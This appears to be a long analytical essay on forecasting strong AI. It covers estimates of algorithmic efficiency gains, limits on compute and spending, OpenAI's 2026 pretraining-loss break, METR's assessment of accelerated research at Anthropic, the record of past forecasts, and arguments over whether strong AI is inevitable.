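L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of words or word pieces in the training data, and E is the irreducible loss. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. They then assumed that better methods increase the effective values of N and D at a constant exponential rate, and fitted that rate to the results. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months.

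The 22,000-fold gain comes from extending this rate over nine years. Ho and colleagues found no gain that large between any two models in their data, and warned that some new methods might do little for small networks. They also assumed that every developer had equally good methods in a given year. In his later essay, Anson Ho called this assumption "clearly false" and accepted that it might have made the estimate much too high.

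Gundlach and colleagues looked for the gain in experiments. They took a small Transformer, the kind of network that most language models use, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but all the improvements together gave only 7.9, because they partly overlap. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data and some further changes raised the total to about 76, nearly 300 times less than 22,000.

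They found most of the missing gain by comparing Transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one piece at a time and carries a running memory. To reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach a lower one, it needed 29 times as much. They extended the two curves to about 10^22 operations, where the trend for notable models stood in 2023, and estimated these gains:

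- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers
- 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla rule for balancing network size against data
- 2.6-fold from everything else they counted

Together, the changes multiply efficiency by about 3,400. Measured in logarithms, 88% of that gain comes from the first two changes, whose benefits grow with scale. This contradicts Genewein and colleagues, who attribute most progress in efficiency to many small improvements.

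Ho points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 operations, so the curves extrapolate about five orders of magnitude beyond them. Gundlach and colleagues also note that few people have tried to scale LSTMs well, and more careful tuning might narrow the gap.

### Better data or better models

None of these estimates shows how much of the gain came from better training text. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data mattered far more than most changes to the networks.

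Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared how much better data and better models had each contributed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a network and one public collection of text, then trained networks on different combinations of the two. They compared the networks by their scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, because loss on one fixed text would not have given a fair comparison. At 10^19 operations of training compute, better data had reduced the compute needed for a given score 12.0-fold, and better models had reduced it 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, data supplied about two thirds of the gain.

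The data had changed a great deal. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion word pieces from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 collection drew on the whole web, and its makers had trained a program to select the text most likely to improve a model.

Patel and Han doubt that the ratio holds for large models. A small network has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one can learn from a lot of mediocre text, and careful filtering may leave it with too little training text. They also think compute savings are the wrong measure of model research. Many changes to networks were valuable because they kept very large training runs from failing, a benefit that no test on small networks would detect.

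| Estimate | What it compares | Gain | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Compute to match AlexNet, 2012 to 2019 | 44 | 1.7 |
| Ho and colleagues | Compute for a given loss on text, 2014 to 2023 | 22,000 | 3.0 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small runs | Compute for a given loss, 2012 to 2023 | under 100 | under 1.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, larger runs | The same, extrapolated to the 2023 trend for notable models | 3,360 | 2.1 |
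| Patel and Han | Compute for a given test score, 2019 to 2025 | about 44 | 1.9 |
| Epoch AI's essay | Best guess for all training, including later stages | | 10 (2 to 50) |

Ho's guess of tenfold a year is much higher than the experimental results, partly because it covers more. After pretraining, developers now train models to reason through problems and carry out tasks, and none of the experiments in the table measured the gains from this training. Better data can also raise test scores more than it improves predictions of ordinary text, which may be why Gundlach and colleagues attributed at most a factor of three to data.

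Some of the gains these studies attribute to software come from compute used in another training run. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Ho's essay cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model BERT and took about 3% as much compute to train. Studies usually count only the compute used to train the small model, so the contribution from BERT's compute is recorded as an improvement in efficiency.

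### Software gains that come from hardware

Suppose that the reducible loss of an old design falls as C^(−α1) and that of a new design as C^(−α2). If the new design is trained with compute C, the compute that the old one would need for the same loss is larger by a factor of

k × C^(α2/α1 − 1)

where k is a constant. If the exponents are equal, the new design has the same advantage at every scale. If α2 is a third larger than α1, its advantage grows as the cube root of compute, so a thousandfold increase in compute makes it ten times larger.

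Gundlach and colleagues assume that the compute of notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, their fitted curves imply that the advantage of modern Transformers over LSTMs grows by roughly 63% a year, even if nobody invents anything. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, the same series of models shows no progress over time, only a constant advantage of roughly twofold from one improved component. Researchers can therefore find fast progress or none, depending on which old method they use for comparison.

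If most efficiency gains depend on scale, they also depend on whatever makes compute grow, including cheaper chips. Improvements in price-performance account for 31% of the growth in compute, based on figures from Genewein and colleagues. Crediting 88% of algorithmic progress to compute growth as well would raise price-performance's share of the growth in effective compute from 17% to about 29%. That estimate is probably too high, because somebody had to invent the Transformer before more compute could produce efficiency gains from it.

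Dependence on compute also makes good new ideas harder to recognize. A method that helps in a huge training run may look ordinary, or even harmful, in a small test, so researchers with little compute may discard it.

There are two good reasons to doubt that software depends on hardware as closely as this suggests. First, Tom Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that AI companies probably measure their methods against those of a few months or a year earlier, when compute was only a little lower. In his invented example, compute triples in a year and the new methods appear 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones. Tested at the previous year's scale, they would still be 2.5 times as efficient. The effect of scale is large only when researchers compare methods many years apart.

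*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the result from Gundlach and colleagues but suggests another explanation for it. Researchers may have developed methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If that growth stopped, they could look for methods that do more with a fixed amount of compute. Nobody has tested this, since compute has grown throughout the period.

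### How long spending can keep growing

Spending has the least room to keep growing. If the cost of the largest training run grew 3.5-fold a year from GPT-4's $40 million in 2022, a single run would cost about $900 billion in 2030. The hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, have a combined capital budget of $777 billion for 2026, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. It also collects forecasts of $1.1 to $1.2 trillion for every year from 2027 to 2030, with no growth after 2027.

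These companies are also running out of income to spend. Epoch AI found that their capital spending had grown about 70% a year since 2023, while their cash from operations had grown only 23% a year. On those trends, spending overtook that cash around the third quarter of 2026, and any further growth in spending has to be funded by borrowing or by investors.

Developers can also enlarge a training run by running it for longer or by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, but both methods have limits. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that leading developers will reach this limit around 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute at 10% to 15% at the end of 2025, and the combined share of the five best-resourced developers at probably under half. Even if OpenAI obtained all the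 rest, its compute would grow only seven- to tenfold, which is less than a year and a half of growth at the recent rate.

The supply of chips may be an even harder limit than money. AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced production capacity, according to 80,000 Hours, so their production cannot keep growing by displacing phone chips. The organization thinks the supply of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, might limit growth in chip production to 20% a year from 2029. With each chip improving 30% a year, the compute available for AI would grow about 50% a year instead of three- to fivefold.

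A slowdown in compute would probably slow algorithms too, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that algorithmic efficiency A improves at the rate

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−b) × E^c

where E is the compute for experiments, and b and c are positive constants. Dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to E^c/A^b. This can stay constant only if A^b grows as fast as E^c, so in the long run A grows at c/b times the growth rate of E. Halving the growth of compute then halves the growth of efficiency.

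The next table applies this to the figures from Genewein and colleagues.

| Assumption | Growth in effective compute per year | Time for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| All three trends continue | 11 times | 2.9 years |
| Spending stops growing, algorithms keep their pace | 4.5 times | 4.6 years |
| Spending stops growing, algorithms slow in step with compute | 2.1 times | 9.3 years |

Suppose that spending stops growing in 2030 and algorithmic progress slows with it. If strong AI needs a million times the effective compute of 2026, it would arrive in 2036 instead of 2032. If it needs a billion times the 2026 level, it would arrive in 2045 instead of 2035. The slowdown spreads out the possible arrival dates after 2030 but doesn't change earlier ones. The chance that strong AI arrives in any particular year should therefore be highest while compute is growing fastest.

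Whitfill and colleagues reached a similar result for coding tasks. Using OpenAI's projections of its spending, they estimated that AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend implied. AI has since moved ahead of the old trend, so the four-year delay is more informative than the dates. *Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic and forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Progress like that of the six years after ChatGPT's release would then take 20 to 25 years.

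80,000 Hours concludes that AI will either reach AGI by around 2030 or slow down significantly. It estimates, very roughly, a 40% chance that transformative AI arrives within the next few years and a 30% chance that it arrives after that but before 2036. Its definition of AGI is stricter than that of strong AI in one respect, because AGI must do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans.

The best reply is that the limit on spending depends on what AI earns. A company might spend a trillion dollars on a model that could replace a large part of the world's office work, but not on one that brings in ten billion. Revenue has grown fast enough to make this plausible. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026, and that Anthropic's grew even faster. 80,000 Hours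 estimates that at current trends, AI revenue could reach trillions of dollars in one to three years, which would give chip makers and power companies a strong reason to expand. AI could also take over some of the research, which would break the link that Whitfill and colleagues assume between algorithms and compute.

The reply is a strong argument against any fixed ceiling on spending, but it holds only if revenue keeps tripling for several more years, and the chart Quiggin linked to in November already showed spending on AI use as flat. Money also cannot remove all the delay, because larger projects take longer to plan and build, and investors usually want to see results before they pay for the next one. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between starting a project and using the result.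 On that estimate, OpenAI's first trillion-dollar cluster of chips would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

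## The faster progress of 2026 and the forecasts it overtook

AI progress sped up in 2026. With its new models, OpenAI improved text prediction about seven times as fast as in the preceding years, and METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. Most forecasters, including some of the optimistic ones, had expected slower progress. Several analysts expect progress to slow after 2027, as developers run short of money and chips.

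### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses (labelled log-perplexity) of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5 from 2022. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model that has read the first three words gives "chocolate" a probability of one half, its loss on that word is 0.69, and if it gives one quarter, the loss is 1.39. The published figures are averages over all the tokens (words and word pieces) in a test text.

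OpenAI's test text is a fixed sample of its own code, which it kept out of the training data. Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the results for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year before that date and by about 0.156 per year after it, 7.1 times as fast. METR's other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

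A fall of 0.022 in the loss raises the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token by about 2%, and a fall of 0.156 raises it by 17%. On the fitted lines, the loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months to November 2026, more than in all the years between GPT-3.5 and the break.

Loss was unusually flat in the years before the break. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss despite being almost three years apart. The steep fall began with GPT-5.3.

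Part of the curve's shape may come from how loss was measured. GPT-4o used a different tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) from GPT-4, so their losses may not be directly comparable. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually produces longer tokens, which are individually harder to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the chart understates progress in 2024 and makes the later break look sharper. OpenAI also acknowledged that its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape was an artefact. Mowshowitz doubted this but thought it possible.

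Ord also objected that recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code in particular. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, offers some evidence against this. He measured losses on web pages, code and miscellaneous text for 19 models whose weights anyone can download, and the three sets of results agreed closely. But he did not test OpenAI's models, and OpenAI may have increased the share of code in its training data more than other developers did.

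### Abilities that loss does not measure

A model can have low loss on code and still be unable to write a working program. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to solve problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage. He finds loss useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but according to Techkoll he also reports that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved Anthropic's models while hardly changing their loss.

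*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Epoch AI measured a gain of 16.6 points a year for leading models, and at that rate the 22-point gap equals about 16 months of progress.

These scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one number. According to Epoch AI, progress on the index had already sped up once, in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI also notes that METR's time horizon began to grow about 40% faster in October of that year. One index that Epoch AI examined, based on a programming test, showed no change in pace. That test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers had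 not emphasized in their reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's loss therefore stayed nearly flat through a period of fast progress. A forecaster who watched only that curve in 2025 would have wrongly concluded that AI was stalling.

### Why the loss fell faster

In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that the faster progress can be explained without automated research. OpenAI had failed for about two years to make its pretraining runs larger. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems with large runs, applied the ideas it had accumulated, and then scaled up several times in quick succession using chips it already had. The largest runs take an estimated three to four months, which fits the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2.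 gw calls this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat", without claiming that it is definitely right.

Scaling laws give some support to this account. If loss follows the usual formula, it falls each year by roughly

α × (L − L∞) × ln(G)

where L − L∞ is the reducible loss, α is the exponent and G is the factor by which effective compute grows in a year. For the loss to fall 7.1 times as fast, ln(G) has to be at least 7.1 times as large. The growth this requires depends heavily on how fast OpenAI was progressing before.

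| Growth in effective compute for pretraining before 2026 | Growth needed in the nine months after the break |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times a year | 9 times |
| 2 times a year | 40 times |
| 11 times a year | 350,000 times |

The last row uses the usual industry-wide estimate, and no developer could achieve the growth it implies. The growth in the first two rows is possible. If efficiency triples each year, two years of unused research would supply a ninefold gain by itself, and larger training runs would add more. The sevenfold ratio thus reflects both how little OpenAI's pretraining had improved before 2026 and how much it improved afterwards.

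GPT-4.5 also supports gw. OpenAI released this unusually large model in early 2025, and Mowshowitz notes that its loss was about the same as that of the much later GPT-5.5. A larger network had therefore achieved part of the 2026 gains a year earlier.

Better algorithms are part of gw's explanation, but their contribution is hard to separate from that of scale. A developer that had put off large runs would see the benefit of what Davidson calls scale-dependent algorithms only once it made one. Raschka would like OpenAI to publish the same chart with training compute in place of dates. If the new models lie on the old curve of loss against compute, scale explains the break, and if they lie well below it, better methods contributed too.

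The third explanation is that AI had begun to speed up the research. Patel and Han cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's reason to expect this in pretraining. Much of the past improvement in training data came from trying different selections of text and keeping whatever worked, and automated researchers could run many such trials. Lorica reports, however, that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027. He evidently thinks most of AI's contribution is still to come.

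Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, helps somewhat to decide between these explanations. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years. Anthropic also relies heavily on AI for its research, so if AI assistance had caused most of OpenAI's break, Anthropic's curve should probably show one almost as sharp. A stall that only OpenAI had suffered would explain the difference. The two companies used different test texts, so their slopes aren't directly comparable, but on present evidence gw's explanation is the most likely one for most of OpenAI's break.

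### Why other measures show no break

METR found no matching break in the ECI or in its own METR Capability Index, although one might expect test scores to jump if models suddenly got much better at prediction. Techkoll reports that METR researchers suggested a reason on 5 December, in a note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual reports. Models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, for example to work through a problem in steps. Progress in this skill can raise test scores while the base model's loss hardly changes, and OpenAI's models have differed over time in how much of their performance comes from this skill and how much from better prediction.

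Ivanov's results fit this hypothesis. He predicted the ECI scores of his 19 models from their loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. About half of those models' progress therefore came from something other than lower loss. He warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies' models.

Better prediction must have contributed far less than half of OpenAI's progress before 2026, because the loss was nearly flat. If it contributed a tenth, making that part seven times as large would raise the total rate of progress by only 60%, which the index could easily miss over a few months. OpenAI's top score in Epoch AI's data rose by 3.5 points between December 2025 and March 2026, and the uncertainty in a single score is about two or three points. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full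 title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities METR tracks "are getting harder to measure".

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

OpenAI's losses cover only pretraining, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the whole of model development. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees working at Anthropic. They interviewed staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

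METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. Such tasks have results that someone can check, and METR was unsure how closely scores on them track usefulness in ordinary work. AP (2026) reported a broader claim, that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

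The public evidence is mostly a single trend line, from Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices of method give figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

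METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the speedup, but called this figure substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's pace of progress doubled, the estimate implies that it would have risen by 20% without AI assistance. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers had seen "signs of life".

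Outsiders cannot check how METR reached these judgements. METR reports that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could speed up other developers. The redacted evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and an analysis of what might limit further acceleration. METR adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

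Anthropic's private figures had been close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible.

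### A one-time gain or a lasting acceleration

A later comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), by the pseudonymous blogger of that name, gives a rival explanation for Anthropic's speed-up. OpenAI's rate of progress on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate did not change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's speed-up may have had the same cause as OpenAI's, which was large-scale reinforcement learning. Nobody credited OpenAI's speed-up to AI coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

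This fits the timing well, and METR thought that factors other than AI probably influenced the start of the acceleration. It fits less well with data from Anthropic's unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that the data from public models alone could reflect a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with no change in pace before or after. With the internal models included, the line also gets steeper.

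dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart on various assumptions. Allowing for a jump at Mythos still left later progress 1.63 times as fast as before, or 1.69 times if the new slope began ten weeks after Anthropic started using an early version of the model. dprkay's own guess is that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and doubled only recently. Hiring probably explains part of this, since two of the eleven researchers whom METR quoted mentioned it, one of them as the biggest factor.

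These explanations imply fairly similar things about the current pace and differ mainly in what they imply about the future. A new training method can raise the rate of progress once and leave it there, while help from AI could keep raising it, because each better model is also better at assisting with research.

Compute could still limit that feedback. dprkay cites OpenAI data showing that its researchers at the 90th percentile of AI use were using $7,500 worth of tokens a day by mid-August 2026, twice as much as five weeks earlier. At list prices, that is almost $2 million per researcher in a working year. Even if OpenAI's real costs are a tenth of that, as dprkay supposes, spending could double only a few more times before it became hard to sustain. After that, further help from AI would depend largely on cheaper computation or more efficient models, so the price of compute would again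 affect the pace of progress, this time through the cost of running AI researchers.

### How the forecasts did

Benjamin Todd argued in a 2025 guide for 80,000 Hours that AGI might well arrive by 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checks his own and other people's forecasts against 18 months of progress.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
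|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% at the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
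| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (survey of AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted within six months took six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, was among the most accurate forecasts. Events have moved at 70–90% of the speed it predicted, so a development it expected in 18 months would have taken 20 to 26 months.

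Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems was about 28 years too late. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Armstrong and colleagues had thought the timing of this kind of advance was the hardest to predict.

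Todd attributes his other errors to two mistakes. Early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He had also misjudged how test scores grow. They tend to follow an S-shaped curve, on which going from 10% to 20% takes about as much progress as going from 2% to 4%.

The natural scale for such a curve is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score. Todd's two forecasts for FrontierMath imply growth of 1.1 to 1.4 a year on this scale, but the actual rate between the end of 2025 and September 2026 was about 4.2 a year, three to four times as fast. Correcting for the shape of the curve would therefore have removed only part of his error.

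These misses are less independent than they look in a table. If the faster trend since 2024 continued, forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue would all be too low. Todd's own score rests on only five formal forecasts, and the outcomes of three fell within his stated ranges. He may have been too optimistic in predicting revenue of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

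Forecasters who study the automation of AI research were also surprised. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

### Surveys that moved by more than a decade

Expert opinion can move quickly, as two large surveys by Katja Grace and co-authors show. Sarma and colleagues, who reviewed forecasting methods for the research organization RAND, compare the two. In the 2023 survey, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the survey from the year before. The date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

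Both surveys asked about targets more demanding than strong AI, since a machine with ordinary human ability need not beat people at everything. The answers in the 2023 survey are also hard to reconcile. The forecast date for machines that do all the work is 69 years later than the one for machines that are better than people at every task. Companies might adopt such machines slowly, and people might prefer human workers for some jobs, but 69 years is a very long delay. Changing the wording of a question can also move the forecast date by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the median moved between the surveys.

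Sarma and colleagues therefore trust the direction of the change more than any particular date, because surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all shifted to earlier dates. This argument is only moderately strong, since the people behind all three methods follow the same news about the same AI systems.

A long run of shifts towards earlier dates suggests that forecasters were reacting too slowly to new evidence. If a forecast used all the available evidence, new evidence should be about as likely to push it later as earlier. A forecaster who expects next year's estimate to be earlier should move this year's estimate now. A single large shift, however, can be a reasonable response to a surprise.

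### Errors in the slow direction

Underestimating the speed of progress is as bad a forecasting error as overestimating it. A common penalty for a probability forecast is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Todd gave the mathematics result a probability of 7%, so the penalty is 2.66. A forecaster who gives 93% to an event that doesn't happen receives the same penalty.

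The two kinds of error should affect beliefs about strong AI differently, though. Reaching milestones early makes it more likely that strong AI will come at all, and it leaves upper limits on the date intact. A researcher who said that AI would solve a famous problem by 2054 was right about the upper limit and badly wrong about how soon it could happen. But bounding the date also requires a lower limit, and early arrivals count against that limit just as late ones count against the upper one.

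Errors in forecasts of distant dates are also easier to detect when the forecast is too late than when it is too early. By October 2026, a forecast of 2054 could have proved too late but not too early. A fair count would have to wait until all the forecast dates had passed. Forecasts of test scores and revenue on a chosen day avoid this problem because the results can be above or below the forecast. Those results were also mostly higher than people expected.

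Forecasters have erred in both directions, so others can't correct their dates by a constant factor. Simon's date for a chess program that could beat the world's best player was thirty years too early, experts' dates for Go were about ten years too late, and Moravec's household robots failed to arrive on time. Todd reports better results after he fixed his two mistakes at the end of 2025, but a forecaster who moves every date earlier because of 2026 could easily move them too far.

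Early arrival also gives governments and companies less time to prepare. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI forecasts to the scenarios used by defence planners, who prepare for serious possibilities without first agreeing on how likely they are. They recommend deciding in advance which developments should prompt a review of existing plans, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks on its own, or substantially automating more than half of AI research.

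## Whether strong AI is inevitable

Governments that expect strong AI can prepare for it or try to delay it. Sutton and McGinnis argued that trying to delay it would fail. In 2026 the leaders of AI companies proposed limits on their own progress, and two members of the US Congress proposed banning the most advanced systems. These proposals test that argument in practice.

### The case for inevitability

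Sutton did not call strong AI inevitable, but he thought it very probable unless humanity destroyed itself first. He gave two reasons.

The first is that every small step toward strong AI earns money. Customers pay for a translation program or coding assistant that is a little better than last year's, so a company can make progress toward strong AI without ever deciding to build it. Fusion researchers had no such series of products to sell.

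The second is that too many independent actors could take the next step. Suppose that n actors are able to build strong AI and that each refrains with probability a. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them refrain is

a^n

With a = 0.99, this probability is 37% for a hundred actors and 95% for five. Sutton's argument is therefore strong if the actors are numerous and independent, but much weaker if there are only a few or if they are all bound by the same law.

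McGinnis was replying to Bill Joy, the former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who had urged the world to give up technologies that could lead to strong AI. McGinnis thought no country would give them up alone, because computing had become essential to military power. If the United States stopped, hostile governments would have more reason to continue.

McGinnis thought a treaty would fail too, because inspectors could not enforce it. Building a nuclear bomb takes a few known technologies and a great deal of infrastructure, whereas strong AI has many possible routes, and McGinnis wrote in 2010 that AI research "can be done in a garage". Joy had suggested that scientists take an oath not to do dangerous AI research. McGinnis replied that many would refuse, that governments would not let others keep the oath, and that even a willing scientist could not tell which discoveries would lead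 to strong AI.

### Three meanings of inevitable

People who call strong AI inevitable may mean any of three things:

- It is possible in principle.
- Someone will certainly build it if civilization lasts.
- Nobody can delay it.

Sutton's premise that people are biological machines supports the claim that strong AI is possible. It doesn't follow that anyone will build it, since many possible machines don't exist.

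The second claim is persuasive largely because the future is long. Even if the chance that someone builds strong AI were only 2% a year, the chance over a century would be 87%. A ban would prove the claim wrong only if it held almost everywhere for as long as civilization lasts. But the claim doesn't include a date, so someone who accepts it can still expect a law to delay strong AI by ten years.

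A forecast of timing depends on the third claim, which has the least support. Sutton and McGinnis argued that a permanent, worldwide ban would fail. A delay is easier to achieve, because it has to bind only the actors close to succeeding, and only for a while.

### Fisher and Severini's critique

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that forecasts of this kind depend on contested views about how technology changes. It uses the term "transformationalists" for people who expect AI to transform society. Strong transformationalists think this is certain, and weak ones think it is likely. Weak skeptics also make long-range forecasts but expect slower growth, while strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully forecast so far ahead.

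Fisher and Severini trace the strong position to extrapolated growth curves. One of their examples is the historian Henry Adams, who in the 1900s extrapolated from the growth of coal production to predict that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil is more careful. He accepts that each technology follows an S-shaped curve and levels off, but expects a steeper curve to follow each time.

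Skeptics have made similar mistakes with S-curves. Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected use to level off at about 72%. Fisher and Severini put American internet use at about 92% and still rising.

In their view, anyone who expects strong AI soon has to answer three questions that science cannot settle. Can something non-biological be intelligent, and could we tell? How far ahead can anyone predict technology? Will innovations keep growing faster than the bottlenecks that slow them? Progress stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster, grows steadily if the two grow at the same rate, and accelerates only if innovations grow faster.

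The critique works well against anyone who claims certainty, but less well against Sutton, who gave a probability and a mechanism. Fisher and Severini also ask too much when they require technology to keep growing exponentially. If strong AI needs a thousand times today's effective compute, progress has to continue for ten doublings and could then stop.

Events have weakened some of the skeptical evidence. The economist Daron Acemoglu had argued that a machine that learns from people would not do better than them. That is hard to reconcile with AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics in 2026.

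Their point about competition has held up better. People who believe strong AI is coming anyway have a strong reason to build it first, so they help bring it about. They write that if strong AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of strong AI can therefore change the date it predicts.

### Technologies that people held back

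In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) challenged the assumption that people always build what they can. She listed valuable technologies that governments or scientists had slowed or abandoned. The table gives some of her examples, with a judgement added on how well each applies to AI.

| Technology | What held it back | How well it carries over to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human cloning and gene-edited babies | Laws and moral objections in many countries | Poorly, since a country that abstains loses little money or power |
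| Recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms) | A voluntary moratorium in 1974, then safety rules | Fairly well for a short delay, though the scientists were few and had little money at stake |
| Vaccines against strep A | The US drug regulator barred human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s | Partly, since one regulator controlled a large market |
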